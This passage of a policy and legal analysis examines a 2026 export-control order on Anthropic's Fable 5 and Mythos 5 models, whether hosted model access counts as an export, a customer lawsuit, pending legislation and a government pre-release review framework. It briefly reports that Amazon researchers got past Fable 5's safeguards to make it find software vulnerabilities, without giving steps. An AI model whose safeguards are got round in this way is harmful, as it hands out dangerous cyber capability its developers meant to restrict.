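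Nothing public suggests that breaking one of the promises is an offense in itself, and outsiders could hardly tell whether Anthropic had supplied a "significant" amount of computing power. Commerce's sanction is to restore the license requirement, after which serving foreign users without a license could again lead to penalties. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring the requirement and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. He could also restore it if "circumstances change", even if Anthropic had kept every promise.

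This arrangement favors Commerce, but it may not improve security. A company facing a vague threat has reason to please officials, which does not always reduce the risk of attacks. For example, it may respond to a complaint from officials by adding a filter that inconveniences programmers.

Much of the settlement was not made public. Journalists obtained the letters, but Axios and Semafor did not name the institutions in the annex. Amazon's report, the NSA's review and CAISI's test results remained unpublished. In mid-July, Spencer Fane wrote that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments were still undisclosed. Customers who had built products on Fable had no part in the talks and were not promised notice if the controls returned.

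### Whether Anthropic kept its promises

At the start of September, Lutnick told Axios that the administration trusted Anthropic and that "They've done what we asked." That same week, he introduced Brown to a room of ministers from the G20 countries. His statement is good evidence that Commerce had no plans to restore the controls, but weaker evidence that Anthropic kept each of its promises, because he had his own reasons to present the settlement as a success.

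Anthropic published the draft severity scale and opened the reporting program, as promised. It also appears to have kept its promise of early access when it released Mythos 5.1 on September 1. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, American testing organizations got the model before release while Britain's AI Security Institute did not. There is little public evidence about whether Anthropic kept its promises on computing power and joint research teams.

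Anthropic later relaxed one of the restrictions at the center of the dispute by letting all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. It said the new model also produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do in June. The change fits the severity scale, since Anthropic already allowed the same work on its Opus 5 model. It also suggests that the June filter did more to end the standoff than to meet a lasting security need.

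### When Mythos 5 reached foreign partners

Foreign organizations waited much longer for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. On June 2, before the order, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 new organizations would join the project. After June 30, Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the foreign organizations among them. But it restored the model only to US organizations at first and said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access at home and abroad. Commerce, or other parts of the government, thus kept an informal say over who received the model after the formal control ended.

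The earliest foreign access to Mythos 5 with a clear public date appears to be that of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed on September 10, 72 days after Commerce lifted the controls, that ENISA had access (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). Some foreign companies may have had more limited use of the model before then, because Anthropic let Enterprise customers run its code-scanning product on Mythos 5 starting August 21 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

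The order was only one cause of ENISA's delay. Anthropic and European officials had been negotiating since late May and spent months discussing what kind of access the agency should have, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defense. By the time its tests began, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to other partners but not to ENISA.

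## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Anthropic's foreign customers used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending prompts to a server and getting answers back, and never received a copy of either model. To restrict their access, the Commerce Department had to treat using a model as exporting it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover mere usage. No court is known to have ruled on that theory.

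According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a license for "sending or taking" either model out of the United States and for "release of the model" to a foreign national. A customer in Toronto could fall under either requirement, but a German student in Chicago could fall only under the second.

The two provisions Lutnick cited let Commerce restrict exports, reexports and in-country transfers, but neither makes any other activity an export. If using a hosted model is none of these, the order had no legal basis as applied to customers, however serious the security risk.

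### Whether a model is an item

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology, and the government's easiest argument is that the weights are technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. The control list no longer has an entry for weights, but section 744.22 also covers unlisted items.

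But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. To count as technology, a model has to be information necessary for developing, producing or using something else, and Lutnick did not identify what that was. Commerce could have argued that Mythos 5 helps people produce software for breaking into computers. But the information has to be necessary, not just helpful, and Anthropic's tests suggested that weaker models could do at least the work described in Amazon's report.

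Commerce could also classify a model as software, since it runs on a computer and does useful work. That would help it control copies sent abroad but not access by foreign staff in the United States, because the deemed export rule excludes object code. The table shows the consequences for an unpublished model.

| If the model is | Sending a copy to Toronto | Giving a copy to a Canadian engineer in San Jose |
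|---|---|---|
| Technology | Export | Deemed export |
| Source code | Export | Deemed export |
| Object code | Export | Not a deemed export |

Each row assumes that someone receives a copy. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not its ordinary users.

### What BIS told cloud companies

The EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted, so companies relied on advisory opinions, which are letters in which BIS answers questions about particular situations. BIS published three on cloud computing.

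The first concerned services that store a customer's data or run programs on it. BIS (2009) received the question in October 2008, when such services were fairly new, and concluded that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) explains that the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. The customer could still be an exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) says that the customer, not the provider, would be in trouble if controlled data went somewhere it was not allowed to go.

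In January 2011, BIS issued the second opinion, listed in its *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". BIS applied the same reasoning to the provider's own foreign staff, concluding that a provider that is not exporting its customers' data does not make a deemed export when a foreign administrator maintains the system.

The third opinion is closest to the Anthropic case. In September 2014 someone asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about online stores whose customers use all of an application's features in the cloud without downloading it. According to the lawyer DeButts (2014), BIS replied that letting someone use export-controlled software only in the cloud does not export it to that person. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* uses Adobe Photoshop to illustrate the problem. A foreign user who runs Photoshop on an American server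 can edit pictures as if it were installed at home, without ever having a copy of the program.

None of BIS's three opinions was about a program that writes new technical information for its user. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), summarizes BIS's position as covering foreign users who cannot download the software and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. Nixon Peabody warned in *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) that the first two opinions addressed only a few scenarios.

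The opinions are also interpretations, which BIS can change. An agency that reverses itself normally has to explain why, but that duty comes largely from the general law on agency procedure, and ECRA exempts Commerce from most of that law. Companies that built their businesses on the opinions would have good reason to call a reversal unfair, but a weaker case against it in court. BIS also gave them recent reason to rely on its position by leaving hosted access open in its January 2025 rule on model weights.

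### A developer in Vancouver

Suppose a Canadian developer in Vancouver asks Fable 5, running on a server in Oregon, to fix a billing program. The developer works for an American company and has no ties to any intelligence service.

| Step | Under the advisory opinions | Under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the faulty code to Oregon | Nothing leaves the United States | The same |
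| Fable works on the code in Oregon | Use of hosted software, so no export of Fable | Anthropic needs a license, because a foreign person is using Fable |
| The repaired code goes to Vancouver | An export of ordinary code, which should need no license for Canada | The same, but Anthropic cannot lawfully get this far without a license for Fable |

If the developer asks Fable for a program that breaks into a hospital's network and Fable writes one, a potentially dangerous program has crossed the border. BIS could treat that answer as an export in its own right, because the cloud opinions do not exempt a provider that sends controlled technology to its user. Whether the export needed a license would depend on the program, its destination and what the developer planned to do with it.

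If the developer flies to San Jose and asks for the billing repair there, nothing leaves the country, so Commerce would have to show a deemed export. But the developer sees only the repaired billing code, which belongs to the employer, and never sees Fable's weights or source code.

### Arguments for treating access as a release

The hospital example contains the government's best argument. An American engineer who emails a foreign client instructions for building a controlled machine exports technology. A model that writes the same instructions gives the client the same technology. Photoshop is different because its users supply the picture. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology arguably covers dangerous answers from an AI model, such as information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks.

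This argument supports a control on some answers, but the order covered every use of the model, including billing repairs. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never mentioned individual outputs. It adds that an answer does not exist until a user asks for it. It also cites BIS's explanation in its 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

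Rozenshtein sees one way to justify the wider ban. If Anthropic's safeguards could not keep dangerous answers from foreign users, Commerce might have had to stop all foreign use as a precaution to prevent the dangerous uses. The order's legality would then depend partly on how serious Amazon's bypass was, which is the fact the two sides disputed most.

Commerce could also point to *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of doing this. Commerce could argue that a foreign user who can ask enough questions can extract much of the model's ability, so giving that user access is equivalent to handing over the model.

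The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed export rule, so the mere possibility of laborious extraction is not enough to make access an export. The comparison works better for the student in Chicago than for a user in Beijing, because sending object code abroad is an export. For the user in Beijing, the better reply is that no code of any kind leaves the server. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so it is a reason to limit bulk use rather than to stop one developer from repairing a billing program.

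The EAR's rule on passwords and network access codes could also support treating hosted use as an export, since Anthropic's customers use a digital key to reach its models. But the key lets customers query a model without giving them access to its weights, so Commerce would first have to prove that querying a model releases it.

### A worldwide rule based on named countries

Section 744.22(b) covers "specific exports" that risk reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries. Canada is not one of them, but Commerce can reasonably argue for covering exports there, because spies can buy through front companies and resellers in friendly countries.

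Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for requiring a license for every foreign person on that basis, regardless of country or purpose.

The word "specific" is a problem for Commerce because it doesn't describe all future use of a product by anyone who isn't American, though it easily fits a letter about a chip shipment to one reseller. The theory also has no obvious limit, since foreign spies could obtain almost any useful American product through a middleman. If that possibility were enough, the list of countries would hardly restrict BIS at all.

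Commerce could reply that the risk must be *unacceptable*, and that few products are as dangerous as Mythos 5. The order would then depend heavily on Lutnick's unexplained finding of risk. A letter about customers with hidden owners, or about resellers in places known for smuggling, would have been much easier to defend.

### Interim controls and the House letter

Lutnick's other authority was ECRA's provision on emerging and foundational technologies, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which is not tied to military intelligence or to a short list of countries. Its interim controls include informing a person that a license is required. This supports the government's position, because it shows that Congress expected Commerce to use letters in this area.

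The difficulty is that the section applies to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. Commerce could argue that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for that process. Opponents could answer that "interim" refers to the time between identifying a technology and finishing a permanent rule. The opponents seem to have the better reading, because the power to impose controls refers back to technologies already identified. It would also be odd for Congress to set up a careful process that Commerce could skip by sending a letter.

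Four members of the House raised this point on June 18. Two were Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two were Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. In Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they put twelve questions to Lutnick. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and notice process and, if not, what allowed it to bypass the process. They also wanted to know:

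- what facts supported the finding of a military intelligence risk;
- whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard;
- what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted, and who would decide;
- whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers or planned to.

They asked for a response by June 26 and offered to arrange a classified meeting. No written reply seems to have become public. The closest thing to an answer came in July, when BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that no other agency had reviewed the letter or needed to. Kessler may be right about section 744.22, but his testimony weakens the government's position under the emerging technology provision because it suggests that the usual process did not take place.

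Commerce had a more orderly alternative. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the temporary 0Y521 category, once applied to satellite image software, to publish the technical features that concern it. Other developers would then know which models were likely to raise the same concerns. But BIS would need other departments to agree, and it would have to describe the danger precisely enough to put it in a rule.

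### Whether Anthropic had published Fable

Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public, so it could invoke the EAR's exclusion for published material, which the Harvard Law Review essay calls a "plausible out".

The argument that offering Fable to the public counts as publishing it is plausible mainly as a reply to the government's theory that using Fable gives a person enough of the model to count as a release. If that theory is right, offering Fable to the public looks much like publishing it. Otherwise, there was no release in the first place.

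The argument is weaker on its own. Material counts as published only if the public is free to pass it on, and a Fable subscriber cannot pass on the model. Anthropic also blocked access from China. Users can copy and share only the model's answers, most of which go to one person in private. The exclusion does not apply to Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use.

Sanctions law has a similar exclusion. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions, does not let the president restrict "informational materials". Some writers have wondered whether the Treasury could have used IEEPA against Anthropic's foreign customers, since the statute covers services and the Treasury already bars certain cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, that basis would be even weaker, because Anthropic could invoke the exclusion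 for informational materials and because a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to American technology was designed for imports, not exports. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### Getting a court to decide

Most challenges to a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside decisions that are unlawful, arbitrary or badly explained. ECRA exempts actions taken under it from the APA's provisions on judicial review. A plaintiff therefore cannot simply argue that Lutnick ignored evidence or failed to explain why he treated Anthropic differently from OpenAI.

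A plaintiff can still claim that Lutnick acted entirely outside his powers. It could also argue that the exemption protects only what ECRA authorizes, so an order about something other than an export gets no protection. The government would call that circular, because a court would have to decide whether the order was lawful before it knew whether it could review the order. Claims that an official had no authority at all are also hard to win. The lack of a clear precedent on hosted access could help the government, since an official who adopts a debatable reading of a statute has not clearly acted outside it.

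Constitutional claims also remain open. *Junger v. Daley*, the encryption case, held that the First Amendment protects source code, and a model's answers are much easier for people to read than its weights. An American customer could argue that the order cut off information it had a right to receive. Anthropic could argue that the order required it to get official permission before communicating with its users, with no deadline or clear standard for the decision. The government would answer that it was restricting a powerful tool, regardless of the ideas in its output, and that it had a serious security reason. Foreigners abroad generally cannot claim First Amendment rights, so the developer in Vancouver would be a poor plaintiff.

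Anthropic might also claim that the order was retaliation for its public positions. In August 2026 a federal judge in Northern California reached that conclusion about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and also found that Anthropic's products did not pose a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But that ruling does not easily apply to the Commerce order, because Commerce acted after Amazon's warning and can therefore give a reason unrelated to anything Anthropic had said.

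However, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in a parallel case about the Pentagon's label, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a broader complaint about the rule of law. The public learned of the order from Anthropic rather than the government, and no developer could have adjusted its behavior beforehand because no rule existed. Cato also argues that the government should treat similar models alike. These are good reasons for Congress to write a clearer law, but they do not give a judge an obvious ground for striking down the order.

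### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on June 23, 2026 (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225).

Legion is an American company, but its development team includes Canadians who work in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion was well placed to complain because the order applied directly to their use of Fable. The government could argue that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to switch the model off for everyone, but it could not easily say that about the Canadians.

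The complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a small company cannot regain ground lost to competitors while AI is advancing so fast. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and alleged that the government had gone beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the APA allow. Legion also argued that the models are informational materials, which IEEPA bars the government from restricting. That argument is of limited use against a letter based on ECRA, which has no such exception.

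Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary ban on enforcement. A week later Lutnick withdrew the license requirement. There are no public reports of a later ruling, settlement or dismissal, so it is unclear whether the case is still open.

The withdrawal may have made the case moot, meaning that a court no longer has a live dispute to resolve. Legion reportedly asked the court only to cancel the order and stop its enforcement, and the order has now been withdrawn. A claim for money could have kept the case going.

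However, withdrawal does not automatically end a case. A defendant that voluntarily stops the challenged conduct normally has to show that it is not likely to resume. Legion could point out that Lutnick reserved the power to restore the controls. Because the order lasted only 18 days, Legion could also invoke an exception for disputes that end too quickly for a court to decide and are likely to affect the same plaintiff again.

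The government could answer that it lifted the controls because Anthropic had built a new filter and made promises, not to escape a lawsuit. It could add that any future order would probably concern a newer model and different evidence. The case looks moot, but a judge could reasonably disagree. Nothing in the withdrawal suggests that Commerce gave up its view that access to a model can be an export.

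### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have given Commerce much clearer authority. The bill, H.R. 2683, would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Under the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, remote access happens when:

- a foreign person uses a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, to access an item under US jurisdiction;
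- the person is somewhere other than where the item is;
- the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

The developer in Vancouver would meet the first two conditions if the weights or the model count as an item. The German student in Chicago would too, because the definition does not require the foreign person to be abroad. Commerce would not have to prove that either received anything.

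House members were mostly thinking about chips. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the aim as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Representative Michael Baumgartner said the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. But the bill's text refers to any foreign person and doesn't list countries, so it could support an order as broad as the one in June.

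The bill would place some check on Commerce by requiring it to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations, including the risk they address and their likely effect on the economy. Commerce would not need the committees' approval, and the clause mentions regulations but not letters to a single company.

The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had David McCormick's Senate version, listed in WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. In August, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still showed the House bill in committee, and there is no sign that the Senate has passed it since.

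Critics of the June order argue that Congress would not need to give Commerce the power to control remote access if Commerce already had it. Mayer Brown read the bill as a legislative judgment that BIS needed more authority, and Rozenshtein makes a similar point. The debate supports them, since the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items".

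The inference is useful but limited. Only one chamber has passed the bill, and members of Congress in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018. Legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about existing law. Representative Gabe Amo said that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, so one could still argue that it does so implicitly.

The timing of ECRA is better evidence than an unfinished bill from 2026 because it bears more directly on the law a court would have to interpret. By 2018, BIS had been telling companies for nine years that cloud services were not exports. When Congress rewrote the export control statute that year, it did not add remote access. This doesn't prove that Congress approved of the advisory opinions.

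BIS's conduct since June has been mixed. Morrison Foerster describes its November restriction on data centers that serve Chinese companies as a control on the end use of chips. BIS would have had less need to restrict remote access by regulating a physical product if renting out a computer were already an export. Wiley Rein says the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without fully overturning it. But Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS made "contestable" assertions in the rule about the legality of earlier remote access by Chinese companies, so the bureau may be moving away from the advisory opinions.

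### How a ruling could change the controls

A court could settle the dispute in several ways, with very different results for AI companies. The table applies only if Congress does not change the law first.

| If a court decided that | Commerce could | Commerce could not |
|---|---|---|
| Using a hosted model is not an export | Control copies of the weights, including access by foreign staff if weights are technology | Require a license for ordinary foreign customers |
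| Only certain answers are exports | Restrict answers that contain controlled technology | Treat every harmless answer as an export |
| Access itself is an export | Require licenses for hosted models, and perhaps for other cloud software | Ignore the limits in section 744.22 and ECRA |

The middle outcome would suit the technology best, since a provider can filter dangerous requests more easily than it can check nationalities. But it would be hard to run, because Commerce would have to decide which answers are controlled and a provider would have to recognize them in real time. Mayer Brown warns that Commerce could apply the reasoning behind the last outcome to other cloud products, particularly tools that look for software vulnerabilities. That outcome would also force a court to decide whether "specific exports" can mean all foreign use, and whether an interim control can come before the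 interagency process.

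## Government review before release: GPT-5.6 and later models

President Trump ordered the government to create a voluntary process for examining powerful models before their release in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. The government was already building this process when Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then became the first American model that officials held back before its launch. They made a request rather than sending a letter or requiring a license.

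### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns "covered frontier models", which it defines by their cyber abilities rather than by size or training computation. A model that was good at designing pathogens but had little hacking ability would not be covered. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build classified tests for cyber abilities and set a threshold. The NSA's director makes the final determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its next model is to the threshold.

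The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI, which had been testing models since the Biden administration. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, CAISI had recently announced new testing agreements with developers but was told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order.

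The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- help the government choose "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

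Under the order, the 30 days end on the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. A company that wanted banks and power utilities to have a model on September 1 could give it to officials on August 2. The order sets no limit on how long the partners might have the model before the public does.

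Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Other provisions preserve the powers departments have under other laws and prevent anyone from suing to enforce the order. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the June 12 restrictions on Anthropic starkly contradicted section 3(c). They did contradict its spirit, but the section only stops officials from citing the order as their authority for a license requirement, and Lutnick cited the export control laws.

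### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before launch. It knew it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that they stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* describes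 the conversation as a warning not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without that approval. Lutnick may not have mentioned export controls, but he had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. The limit on access applied to all three versions, including Luna, the cheapest. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government, whereas Axios reported that the government had approved them. Altman's remarks fit the Axios version better. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*.

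OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and the quickest way to reach everyone else. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, security teams and foreign partners.

OpenAI's own tests gave officials some reason for concern. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, Sol, the strongest version, roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. Mythos Preview could do that, and this was the ability that worried officials most.

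During the preview, CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

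The White House objected to the term "green light". *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official's statement to Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This was legally correct, but it does not explain why a company that wanted a broad launch in June waited 13 days.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | License requirement, in a letter | Request from White House offices |
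| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Who went without | Foreign persons under the letter; everyone in practice | Everyone except about 20 companies |
| Time until general access | 18 to 19 days | 13 days |
| Published legal basis | Two export control provisions | None |

The request to OpenAI restricted access more broadly than an export control can. OpenAI withheld GPT-5.6 from nearly all Americans because officials asked it to, whereas Anthropic's American users lost access only as a side effect of the letter. Customers also had less to challenge in court because the request was not an order.

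### Kessler's testimony in July

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about the Anthropic letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. S&P Global reported that he said of the letter, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

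When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for that work. He also said that such a letter does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. His answers make CAISI's findings central to the case for the order, but Commerce has not published them, and Anthropic says they were favorable to Fable.

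Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler, who runs export licensing, answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June 2 order. The order disclaims any license requirement, but his answer implied that BIS could impose one on companies that did not follow it.

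Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he expected the government to write more rules on the release of advanced models.

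### Why a developer would volunteer

A developer deciding whether to submit a model has to weigh a definite delay against a possible shutdown. Suppose that review adds 10 days to the testing the company would do anyway, and that a day of forced shutdown does as much harm as three days of delay because customers who have built products on the model start to leave. An 18-day shutdown does as much harm as 54 days of delay. On these invented figures, volunteering is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than 10/54, or about 19 percentage points.

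The threat can work even though Commerce's power to restrict hosted models by letter is doubtful, because a company unwilling to sue has to plan as if the letter were valid. The law firm HSF Kramer concludes that the framework may be voluntary on its face, but that the chance of sudden export controls makes staying out risky. It advises companies to consider negotiating with officials before going to court, because negotiation may be faster.

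However, the threat only encourages cooperation if officials spare the companies that cooperate. Anthropic says it spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before launch, and it received the letter anyway. If this happened often, developers would gain little by cooperating voluntarily. If officials instead treated cooperative companies more leniently, restrictions would depend partly on whether a company had cooperated and not just on what its model can do.

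In August, critics across the political spectrum were calling the arrangement a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors technology, had made the same argument in a post on the day of OpenAI's limited launch (*What Should Be Done*, 2026). No official document requires developers to submit a model. Section 3(c) disclaims any such duty, the White House denied one again in July, and leaks about the finished framework describe submission as voluntary. The critics' claim is about what would happen to a developer that released a model without submitting it, and Kessler's answer to Bera is better evidence of that than the text of the order.

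Their claim is weaker for open-weight models. Published weights fall outside the EAR, so Commerce has little leverage over a developer once the weights are online. It has even less over Chinese developers. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), a source says that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

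### The framework of August 2026

On August 3 the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials went through the final version with those three companies and others, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

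People briefed on the meetings described parts of the review to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed-weight models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Several offices take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

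During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and "employees" have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's use of its own unreleased model, which export controls on customers do not cover. This would also hamper developers, who use their newest models to write code and do research.

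The framework expressly exempts open models after their release. A day after the meeting, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to them.

The promised definitions are not public. The threshold is classified and was never meant to be published, but the order does not classify the framework itself, and observers had expected to read it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

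### Arguments over secrecy and discretion

Officials have a reasonable case for working informally. GPT-5.6 went from a White House request to general release in about two weeks, much faster than an agency could write a rule. Models also change quickly, so a fixed threshold like the one in the 2025 rule on weights would need constant revision. Publishing the cyber tests could show attackers which abilities worry the government most, and would let developers train their models to do well on them.

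These reasons apply much better to the tests than to the procedure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works." A White House official replied to such complaints that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

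Companies that have not seen the framework have the most reason to complain, because they cannot plan for it, while their largest competitors helped edit the draft. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Some observers think the exclusion could also help open-weight companies, which face fewer hurdles while they catch up. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework's publication in September.

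No appeals process has been published. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can argue with the NSA. A hospital that wants early access cannot show that it qualifies as a trusted partner, because the criteria are not public. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that, before an election, secretly gives early access to one political party's national committee and refuses it to the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

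The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes changes that would keep the voluntary system in place. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. Under its proposal, federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the standards. These centers already do classified work and do not depend on money from AI developers. The Commerce Department's standards agency would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The proposal acknowledges that this outside assessment would take time and money, but the tests could stay secret.

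### GPT-6 and the models after it

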